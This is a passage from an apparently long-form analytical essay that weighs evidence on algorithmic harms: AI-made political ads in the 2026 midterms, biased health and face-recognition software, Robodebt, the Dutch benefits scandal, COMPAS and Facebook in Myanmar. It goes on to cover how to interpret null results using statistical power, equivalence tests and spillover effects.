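These counts are incomplete because journalists can list only the fakes they find, and they may never see a convincing one in a private group chat. The number of fakes is also a poor guide to how many people saw them. And the cost comparison is per fake, although AI's total savings grow with volume. At $200 each, 39 conventional fakes would cost $7,800, but 10,000 would cost $2 million. At the magician's price of $1 each, AI could produce those 10,000 for $10,000.

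Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such volume would achieve little, because making a fake is easier than getting people to watch it. More fakes would compete for the attention of the same partisans, who mostly believe the message already. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the small number of deceptive deepfakes. It found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote a candidate, because deception carried legal and reputational risks. If getting attention is the main obstacle, cheaper AI will not remove it in later elections, although campaigns can buy attention by advertising. But if the risk of punishment is holding people back, deception will spread once they see others get away with it.

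### What changed by the 2026 midterms

Deepfakes became a paid part of American campaigning within two years. By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified at least 164 ads made or altered with AI (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By mid-October, its count had reached 220 ads and $137 million in spending (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). The final total was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

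This money paid for getting the ads seen, which Kapoor and Narayanan had identified as the main difficulty. If all of it had gone to Facebook ads at the 2020 price of about $25 per thousand showings, it would have bought roughly 7.5 billion showings, or 28 for every American adult. By comparison, the average participant in the 2020 experiment who kept political ads saw 132 of them on Facebook in six weeks. The actual number of showings depends on how much campaigns spent on television and what prices they paid, but AI-made ads clearly reached a much larger audience than in 2024.

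More than 70 percent of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026) blame a patchwork of state laws. An unlabeled ad is not necessarily deceptive, since AI may have supplied only a background image. But in Texas, a conservative nonprofit attacked the Senate candidate James Talarico with AI-generated ads that distorted his words and positions, according to *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026).

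Spending figures cannot show whether the ads won votes. The 2020 experiment is an imperfect guide because it found no detectable effect from conventional ads, most of which campaigns showed to their own supporters. A realistic video of an opponent appearing to say something offensive could work differently, especially on voters who know little about that opponent. Deepfakes can also fail. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, but she won with about 63 percent of the vote. Political deepfakes are now being made, but the claim that they can decide an election remains untested.

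In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). A false story is more credible in a real outlet than on a fake account, but the number of stories does not show how many people read or believed them.

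Chatbots are another possible source of false information. In 2026, only 8 percent of American adults said they had asked one for information about the election. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that, in one test, most chatbots answered questions about when, where and how to vote accurately 92 to 95 percent of the time, but were less accurate in Spanish.

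### Losing trust in real evidence

Deepfakes may do damage even if nobody believes them. Experts told Axios that voters might start to doubt real footage (Walker, 2026, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*). Politicians could then dismiss genuine recordings of themselves as AI-generated, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. Bode and Groome describe survey results in which American election officials worried that AI-generated content would undermine confidence in how elections are run.

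Counts of deepfakes cannot measure distrust of real footage, because a voter who has never seen a deepfake may still have heard that any video could be fake. Experiments that remove ads from some people's feeds cannot measure it either if both groups hear these warnings. Researchers could instead show people a mixture of real and fake clips before and after an election, and record how often they reject the real ones as fake. If voters became better at spotting fakes but also rejected more real clips, a test that measured only how many people were fooled would show just the improvement.

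Chatbots may be little help to voters who want to check a suspicious clip. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed, who worked on the study, writes that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves.

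## Harm claims that measurement confirmed, and the record of earlier warnings

The claims about filter bubbles, YouTube radicalization and election manipulation all looked weaker once researchers tested them. But a list of only weakened claims can't show whether claims of algorithmic harm are usually exaggerated, because it leaves out any that held up.

A few confirmed cases cannot show how often claims about algorithmic harm are wrong, but they can show what made it possible to confirm them. Suppose critics made 100 such claims in the 2010s. A book about ten that failed and a book about ten that proved right could both be accurate whether 20 of the 100 claims were right or 80. To find out how often such claims are wrong, someone would have to list them all before knowing the outcomes and then follow every one.

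### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

American hospitals use software to find patients who need extra help, such as a dedicated nurse or more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The program gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically flagged those above the 97th percentile for extra help.

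At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The program predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race, and its maker treated those costs as a measure of need. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to getting care, distrust of doctors and discrimination may all contribute.

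The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so anyone who checked it only against costs would have found almost no bias. The researchers found the bias because they also had diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings.

Their best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black ones, using health data from the year the program was meant to predict, which no hospital has in advance. The researchers also trained new models on the same patients, which gives a more realistic comparison. The high-risk group was 14.1 percent Black when the model predicted costs and 26.7 percent Black when it predicted chronic illness. This is a smaller difference than in the simulation, but still almost twofold.

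The program's maker then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Predicting a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone reduced the bias by 84 percent. Companies rarely reproduce findings against their own products, and this replication makes the claim of unequal selection one of the best-supported in the field. The study did not measure how much patients' health suffered because they missed the extra help.

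### Faces that software misread

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Two standard sets of test photos were mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6 and 86.2 percent), so a program could do well on them while failing on darker faces. The researchers assembled a more balanced set, with photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

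Recognizing a person is a different task from guessing gender. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested recognition in 2019, using 189 algorithms and about 18 million photos. It counted false matches, in which software treats photos of two different people as the same person. Many algorithms made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others, with high rates for people from East Asia and parts of Africa and low rates for Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms from Chinese developers did not have high rates for East Asian faces, and a few of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference between groups. How much a hundredfold difference matters in practice depends on the rates themselves. One error in 100,000 instead of one in ten million may hardly matter, but one in 100 instead of one in 10,000 would.

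False facial recognition matches have hurt people. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after software matched his driver's license photo to a security video. Most of the similar American cases that reporters have found also involved Black people. Most American police forces do not publish how many searches they run, so nobody can calculate how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest nationwide. A false match leads to a wrongful arrest only if officers trust it and skip other checks.

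Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later retested the three companies' gender classification programs, along with programs from two companies not in the first study.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Error in the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

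The three companies that *Gender Shades* had named improved, while the two it had not named did about as badly as those three had before, which suggests that the publicity helped. This evidence avoids the problem that weakens the evidence on YouTube, because the researchers measured the errors before the companies fixed them. The original claim was right about the programs of 2017, so the later improvement does not make it an exaggeration.

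### How Robodebt accused people who owed nothing

Robodebt was an Australian program for recovering welfare payments from people who had supposedly hidden their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If this average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight, they had to disprove the difference or repay part of the benefit.

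A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income while on benefits. But the software spreads the A$13,000 over the whole year, as if the student had earned A$500 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, a total debt of A$2,600, even though the student owes nothing.

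The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a public inquiry. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. It later canceled the debts and refunded the money. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million paid in 2022 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). About 125,000 people will share the new money (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*), an average of about A$3,800 each.

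Records confirm each step of the claim that Robodebt wrongly charged large numbers of people, from what the software calculated to whom the government billed and how much they paid. Simple software was enough to do this damage. It divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, and the government made poor people prove the estimate wrong.

Critics were right about Robodebt long before the government accepted that they were. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, and by the end of 2016 the public was complaining loudly. Yet in April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the system complied with the law. The system continued until after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that it did not.

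The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled another department before the proposal reached cabinet, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. People who relied on the Ombudsman's 2017 all-clear were therefore trusting an investigation based partly on misleading answers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. With that access, experts could have spotted the averaging error without any official's cooperation.

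### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model to pick out suspicious claims for childcare allowance. According to the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, the model used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality. Officials demanded that many parents repay entire allowances, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes or missing paperwork. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

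The data protection regulator had already called the use of second nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority should have deleted its records of second nationality in 2014 but still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

By the end of 2025, the government had recognized 43,753 parents as victims and spent about €6.9 billion on redress, according to its written answers to parliament, *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). A quick first check had rejected 14,805 of these parents, about a third, before a fuller assessment recognized them, so a count based on the quick check would have badly understated the harm.

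But 43,753 is not the number of people harmed by the algorithm, because the model helped choose whom to investigate, while officials and courts applied the strict rules that turned a small mistake into a ruinous debt. Some victims did owe the money but were wronged because officials falsely accused them of intent or gross negligence and refused them a payment plan. The state secretary responsible describes this group in a letter to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). The tax authority also kept a separate fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, for which the regulator fined it €3.7 million (Associated Press, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022). The harm done by the tax authority and the model's use of nationality are both confirmed, but how many families would have escaped harm without the model is unknown.

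### Two correct measurements of one risk score

COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organization ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that its scores meant the same thing for Black and White people. Both used records from Broward County, Florida, and both sets of figures were correct.

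| Broward County defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not arrested again, rated medium or high risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rated medium or high risk, arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the middle row, which shows that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White ones to have been labeled higher risk. Northpointe stressed the bottom row, which shows that the higher-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups.

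The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why the company could not simply fix one problem and keep the other measure equal. Let *p* be the share of a group who are arrested again, *v* the share of flagged people who are arrested again, and *c* the share of people arrested again whom the program had flagged. The false positive rate, which is the share of people not arrested again whom the program flagged, is then:

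false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

If *v* and *c* are both 0.6 in two groups, but 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other are arrested again, the false positive rates are 40 and 17 percent. A program that meets Northpointe's standard and catches the same share of reoffenders in each group therefore fails ProPublica's standard, unless the groups have equal rearrest rates or the program predicts perfectly.

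More data cannot settle which standard matters more. Someone worried about jailing harmless people has reason to prefer ProPublica's, while a judge who wants a score to mean the same thing for every defendant has reason to prefer Northpointe's. The records also contain arrests, not crimes. If police watch Black neighborhoods more closely, a program could predict arrests accurately for both groups and still exaggerate how much crime Black people commit, just as the health program was accurate about cost and wrong about illness. ProPublica did not examine how judges used the scores, so its figures do not show how many people spent longer in jail because of COMPAS.

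### Facebook's part in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Many people in the country reached the internet mainly through Facebook, which carried a great deal of hatred against the Rohingya. Army officers spread some of it through pages that posed as entertainment or news. In August 2018 Facebook removed 52 pages, 18 accounts and an Instagram account, which together had almost 12 million followers. The company later accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using Facebook to incite violence.

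The violence and the propaganda are well documented, but how much the feed algorithm contributed is much harder to establish. Amnesty International argued in 2022, drawing on interviews and Meta's internal research, that Facebook's algorithms had promoted the hatred. That is plausible, since posts that provoked strong reactions would have ranked highly. But people who followed the army's pages would have seen its posts in a chronological feed too, and soldiers acted on orders. Researchers outside Meta have no record of what individual users in Myanmar saw, and don't know what they would have seen under another ranking system.

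In Germany, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when anti-refugee feeling on Facebook was high, attacks on refugees rose more in places with many Facebook users, and that the difference shrank during internet or Facebook outages. Their study is evidence that a social network can contribute to violence, but it doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect, because an outage also removes friends' posts and private groups. No one has tested whether Facebook's ranking caused killings in Myanmar that would not otherwise have happened.

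### What the confirmed claims have in common

The better-supported claims mostly concern software that helps decide something about a particular person, with few steps between the decision and the harm.

| Case | What has to happen before someone is harmed | Record of what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The government sends a bill | Debts and payments |
| Health program | A hospital passes over a sicker patient | Diagnoses and test results |
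| Face recognition | Police trust a false match | Photos of known people, arrest files |
| Facebook in Myanmar | Readers come to hate, and some act on it | Deaths and displacement, but not what people saw |
| YouTube before 2019 | Viewers follow recommendations and change their beliefs | Some viewing records, few beliefs |

A false bill from Robodebt harmed the person who received it, whatever that person thought of it. A feed can radicalize someone only if they keep watching and come to believe what they see, so a claim that it does can be wrong at either step. Institutions also routinely record bills, diagnoses and arrests, so investigators can check them years later.

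COMPAS does not fit this pattern well. The dispute over its fairness continues even though it has a short causal chain, a score about a particular person and a recorded outcome. These features make a claim easier to test, but the claim can still be false, and they do not help resolve disagreements about what counts as harm.

Scientists confirmed the harm from leaded gasoline even though the causal chain was long and the harm was thinly spread. Cars released lead, children took in small amounts, and many lost a few IQ points, too few for a parent to notice. Nobody made a decision about any particular child, but scientists could measure the lead in each child's blood and teeth and compare it with test scores. In the United States, the average blood lead level fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, as the use of lead in gasoline declined.

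A long causal chain therefore need not prevent researchers from confirming a harm if they can measure each person's exposure. Social media companies' logs of what each user saw are comparable to the blood samples, but outside researchers can seldom use the logs. The confirmed algorithmic harms may mostly involve bills and scores because those are the easiest to check. Neither a list of confirmed harms nor a list of failed warnings is a fair sample of all algorithmic harms.

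### The argument from past panics

Skeptics often answer a new warning by pointing to old ones that now seem silly. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, makes a strong version of this argument in an article that the Genetic Literacy Project excerpted as *Tech panic cycle* (2024). The article argues that fear grows when a technology is new and fades as people get used to it, and that alarmists then move on to something else. It concludes that the "tech apocalypse never arrives".

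The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term "moral panic" in his study of the reaction to fights between two British youth groups, mods and rockers, at seaside towns in 1964. In a moral panic, newspapers, politicians and other authorities treat a group or behavior as a threat to society and react out of proportion to the danger. Cohen found that the press had greatly exaggerated the fighting, but he later wrote that calling something a moral panic does not imply that it never happened.

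Such fears are often about media, including radio plays, which few people now worry about. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes a 1941 study in which the pediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had examined were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films.

Such fears may recur partly because of the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that media influence others more than themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the effect in 1983. His examples included a story from the Second World War, in which Japanese planes dropped leaflets urging Black American soldiers not to risk their lives for White people. Commanders withdrew the unit the next day, although Davison found no sign that the leaflets had affected the soldiers. A Pew Research Center survey published in 2025 fits this pattern.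 Among American teenagers, 48 percent said that social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age, but only 14 percent said the same about themselves.

Those answers do not show that the fear is exaggerated. Teenagers may overestimate harm to others or fail to notice harm to themselves. Some may also have been thinking of a few classmates who were badly affected. The third-person effect is a good reason not to treat widespread worry as a measurement of harm, but the harm still has to be measured.

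Orben's paper mainly argues that research on new technologies arrives too late, though it is often taken as support for the skeptics. In the cycle she describes, a new technology alarms the public, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from radio to television to phones. By the time they have useful results, people are worrying about something newer. Orben objects partly because this delays policies needed to make technology benefit society. Late results can leave a real harm in place as easily as they can prolong a false alarm.

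### Critics who believe the advertising

In *You're Doing It Wrong*, the historian Lee Vinsel (2021) gives another reason for exaggerated warnings. Some critics, he argues, accept what companies say about the power of their products and change only the tone, from excitement to horror. He calls this "criti-hype". Many opponents of Cambridge Analytica, for example, believed its marketing about personality targeting, which its own employees doubted. Magid (2024), in *They Built What?!*, notes that generative AI attracts both doomsday predictions and extravagant promises.

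Vinsel accepts that technology can do harm. In a later essay, summarized in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complains that critical researchers prefer to study fashionable new technologies that few people use yet, instead of those doing damage now. Robodebt supports his point, because its method was ordinary arithmetic and it wrongly billed hundreds of thousands of people.

This criticism has a limit, however, because a seller's claim may be true, and a critic who repeats it may be right by accident. Finding out that a warning came from a sales brochure is a reason to look for better evidence, but not a basis for predicting what that evidence will show.

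### False alarms and late lessons

The history of health and environmental hazards seems to support the opposite conclusion from the history of media panics. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) and an earlier volume from 2001 contain studies by scientists and historians of hazards on which governments acted too late. In a typical case, a British factory inspector reported the dangers of asbestos in 1898, and Britain finished banning it a century later.

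In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner also examined how often governments had acted on warnings that turned out to be wrong. They reviewed 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as false alarms and judged that in only four had governments regulated something that turned out not to need it: a 1976 American vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin and on irradiated food, and the response to a corn disease. In many of the other cases, the danger was real or scientists were still unsure. In some, governments had never regulated the supposed danger.

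The result is a strong reply to anyone who cites those 88 cases as proof that precaution usually goes wrong, but it does not show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false. Hansen and Tickner counted mistaken regulation, so a baseless scare that led to no regulation could not count as a false alarm, which would exclude many of the media panics. They also did not count cases where the science remained unsettled, some of which may prove to be false alarms.

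The agency's case histories have the selection problem too. According to the Cambridge Network, the 2001 volume covered concerns that were not taken seriously enough at first but later proved justified. It therefore contains only warnings that came true, while a history of panics contains mainly warnings that did not. The two records also cover different kinds of effects, since asbestos fibers damage lungs whatever the worker thinks about them, while a radio play or a political video affects people through their choices and beliefs.

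### Why neither record decides a new case

Even an accurate success rate for past warnings would be only a starting point, because one good study can outweigh it. Suppose that one in five warnings about new technology proves right, so the odds in favor of a new one are 1 to 4. If a study's result is ten times as likely if the warning is right as if it is wrong, the odds become 10 to 4, a probability of 71 percent. If four in five warnings proved right instead, and the result were ten times as likely if the warning were wrong, the probability would fall from 80 percent to 29.

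Earlier warnings matter more when there is no good evidence yet, but then people have to decide which ones are relevant. They could have compared the complaints about Robodebt with complaints about wrongful debt collection, or with the many complaints about new computer systems that die down. Someone who knew that the software averaged a year's income would not have needed either comparison, because one student's payslips were enough to show the error.

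Calling a reaction a panic doesn't settle the matter either, because judging it disproportionate requires knowing how large the danger is, which is the point in dispute. Cohen could say that the newspapers had exaggerated because he had compared their reports with what happened on the beaches. Anyone who says the public is too worried about teenage phone use, or not worried enough, similarly needs to compare that worry with the harm that phones do.

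## What a finding of no effect can and cannot show

People who doubt that social media does much harm often cite studies that found no effect. When the first experiments from the 2020 election project came out, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that they added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization. Brendan Nyhan, a co-author of one of the experiments, was more cautious. According to Just Security's *The Meta Studies*, he said the findings suggested some proposed fixes for social media might be less promising than hoped.

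To get from "studies found no effect" to "the harm is not real", four things have to be true:

1. The studies would probably have detected a harm large enough to matter.
2. What happened to the participants during the study is a good guide to what happens to a whole society over years.
3. The product has not changed in any important way since the study.
4. The published studies are a fair sample of the studies that people have done or could have done.

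Critics dispute all four, and skeptics have answers.

### How far a null result lowers the odds

Researchers often misread null results. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76 to 85 percent of psychology articles that discuss a nonsignificant result treat it as showing no effect, while only 4 to 8 percent consider that the study may have missed a real effect.

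How much a null result should change someone's mind depends on statistical power. Suppose that before any study, a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a feed causes a certain harm. The study has a false-positive rate of 5 percent, so if the feed is harmless, it returns a null 95 percent of the time. If the harm is real and the study has 40 percent power, it still returns a null 60 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance that the harm is real after a null:

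(0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.21

With 90 percent power, the 0.60 becomes 0.10 and the answer falls to about 0.04. The table also shows what the same reader should think if the study finds the harm.

| Power of the study | Probability of harm after a null | Probability of harm after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 46% |
| 40% | 21% | 77% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, collected more than 16,000 tests from about 2,000 articles and found that the median analysis had about 10 percent power. A null result from a study with so little power is only weak evidence that there is no effect. But the Meta experiments were far from typical, because Nyhan and colleagues had enough participants to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.02 standard deviations.

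Skeptics can also reply that several weak null results can together be strong evidence. Five independent nulls from studies with 40 percent power would lower a reader's estimate of the probability of harm from 30 percent to about 4 percent, about as much as one null from a study with 90 percent power. But this works only if the studies don't share a weakness. If all five lasted a month and the harm takes years to appear, together they are no better evidence against it than one of them alone.

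Statistical power also has to be calculated for an effect of a particular size. The statistics blog Replication Index points out that a claim that an effect is merely positive does not give a single power value. If critics never say how large a harm is, nobody can calculate whether a study was big enough to find it.

### Showing that an effect is small

No test can prove that an effect is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is smaller than a stated size, which is often what people want to know. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual method. Researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter, such as 0.05 SD in either direction. They then test separately whether the data rule out a harm that large and whether they rule out a benefit that large. If both tests succeed at the 5 percent level, the researchers can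 treat the effect as negligible. Checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05 gives the same result.

Suppose two trials of Clipper, the invented video app, both find a difference of 0.01 SD, which is not statistically significant in either trial. In the trial with 5,000 girls in each group, the 90 percent interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.04, which rules out an effect of 0.05 SD. In the trial with 550 girls in each group, the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.11, so an effect of that size is still possible.

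The difficulty is choosing the limit. Drug testing has a standard one: two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio between them falls within 0.80 and 1.25. For lower back pain, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a limit of 9 millimeters on a 100-millimeter scale, the improvement at which patients say they feel "slightly better". Researchers have no agreed limit for political hostility. When Allcott and colleagues removed political ads in an experiment, they ruled out effects above 0.043 SD on polarization. By the rough conversion used earlier for the feed experiments, that is about one point on the feeling thermometer, or a year and a half of the rise in American polarization. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether an effect of that size is negligible or worth worrying about.

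If researchers can't agree on a limit, they can derive one from the study that first reported the effect. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited* sets the limit at the effect size that the original study had only a 33 percent chance of detecting. For an original study with 100 people in each of two groups, that limit is about 0.21 SD. If a much larger study rules out an effect that big, the original study was probably too small to detect whatever real effect exists.

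Equivalence tests are not new or hard to run. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) is a guide for psychologists that comes with a spreadsheet. Yet none of the 599 articles that Murphy and colleagues examined, a third of them from 2021, stated the smallest effect that would matter.

### Harms that strike one user in a thousand

Some serious harms are too rare for an ordinary trial to detect. Suppose a product doubles the risk of some illness, from 0.1 percent of people (p₁) to 0.2 percent (p₂). For 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial needs this many people in each group:

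n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) ÷ 0.000001 ≈ 23,500

Even in a trial of that size, we would expect only about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. The 2020 experiment in which people deactivated Facebook had 19,857 participants. But if two billion people use the product, the increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean two million more cases.

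Averaging everyone's questionnaire scores makes the harm even harder to find. If one additional person in 1,000 is harmed, and that person's score worsens by 2 standard deviations, the average worsens by 0.002 standard deviations. A trial would need almost four million people in each group to detect that change. Researchers looking for a rare illness should therefore count cases.

Skeptics can fairly object that the two million cases come from an assumption, since anyone can suppose that a product doubles a rare risk and multiply by two billion. They can add that a harm too rare for a trial to detect can still be tested with a case-control study, in which researchers compare people who have the illness with similar people who don't. If half the population uses the product and users have twice the risk, two thirds of the victims will be users. A study comparing about 135 victims with 135 other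 people would then have 80 percent power. The weakness of this design is that people who were already unwell may have been drawn to the product.

### From participants to a society

The Meta election experiments assigned users individually, so they could miss effects that reach users through their friends. Suppose users see 20 hostile posts a day when everyone has a ranked feed, and would see 10 if nobody did. Researchers switch one user to a chronological feed, but her friends keep their ranked feeds and pass on 6 of the 10 extra posts, so she still sees 16. The experiment finds a difference of 4 posts, only 40 percent of the algorithm's full effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that technology companies have known about such spillovers for decades and deal with them in their own product tests by assigning whole clusters of connected users to each version.

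Spillovers can shrink an estimate, but they seldom reduce it to zero. If an experiment captures 40 percent of an effect and rules out anything above 0.03 standard deviations, the full effect can be at most about 0.075 standard deviations, assuming that attitudes change in proportion to the posts people see. Critics who think the harm is large despite such a result have to argue that the experiment captured almost none of it.

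Effects that build up over years are harder to rule out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine testing the language app Duolingo by asking long-time users to stop for a week. Their fluency would barely change, and a careless researcher would conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Short studies can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and put on weight, so a two-week trial would make smoking look good for them. In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm on changed opinions but switching it off did not, which suggests that studies that remove a social media algorithm can also miss its effects.

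Skeptics can answer that a slow effect should leave evidence. Longer experiments should find larger effects than shorter ones, and people who joined a platform early should differ from similar people who joined late. If neither is true, appealing to a slow effect starts to look like an excuse. The objection also applies mainly to studies that take the suspect material away. It is weaker against studies that add it, although those may also end too soon.

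Whether a study finds an effect can also depend on what its survey asks. In *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, Iyer and Schroeder (2023) argue that people's views on important subjects rarely change in a few months, even when researchers change one source of information. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, and Schroeder cite an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the algorithm had no effect on general measures of well-being. They recommend also asking people about specific experiences, such as whether they saw something upsetting. Such questions would make null results easier to interpret. But if political attitudes are so stable that three months of a different feed cannot change them, that is still some evidence that feeds do not change them easily, which weakens the claim about polarization.

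Iyer and Schroeder think the largest effects of ranked feeds may be on politicians and publishers. A newspaper might notice that angry headlines get twice as many shares, and start writing angrier ones. People with a chronological feed and people with a ranked feed would then read the same headlines. An experiment comparing the two groups would find no difference, even if the headlines had made both groups angrier.

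This effect can be tested too, because politicians and newspapers publish what they write. Researchers could check whether a party's posts became more hostile after a change in ranking, and whether its speeches in parliament, which no feed ranks, changed at the same time. Iyer and Schroeder's evidence includes statements by politicians and publishers, who have a motive to blame an algorithm for their own choices.

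### Products that change before the results appear

Temporal validity is the extent to which a finding still holds at a later time. The political scientist Kevin Munger made it central to the study of the internet. *Knowledge Decays* (Munger 2019) gives the example of research on censorship before the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010. Governments had been able to control the news by controlling the media, but that stopped working once enough people had phones with cameras and internet access. The older findings may have been correct for their time, but they no longer applied.

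A null result can also go out of date within months. If a trial in 2026 finds that a video app does not harm sleep, and in 2027 the company makes the next video start automatically, the finding still holds for the old version, but nobody knows whether the new one harms sleep. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger points out that the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds took place before Instagram's feed became heavily algorithmic in the summer of 2021. The results were out of date by the time they appeared in 2023. Facebook changed too, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that news became less visible there.

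Munger concludes that one-off field experiments are a poor way to learn about online behavior. Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, think he is too pessimistic. A study can teach people how something works even if its exact numbers go out of date. The germ theory of disease, for example, is useful as advice to look for a microbe, even though many diseases aren't caused by one. They add that many changes are responses to incentives, which researchers can study and partly predict. A finding that hostile posts make people colder toward the other party may still hold after many changes to a feed, because it is mainly about how people react.

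Skeptics' best answer is that findings of harm go out of date just as fast. Critics who set aside the null results of 2020 because Facebook has changed cannot keep citing evidence of harm from 2018 as if it described Facebook today.

### Evidence that companies control

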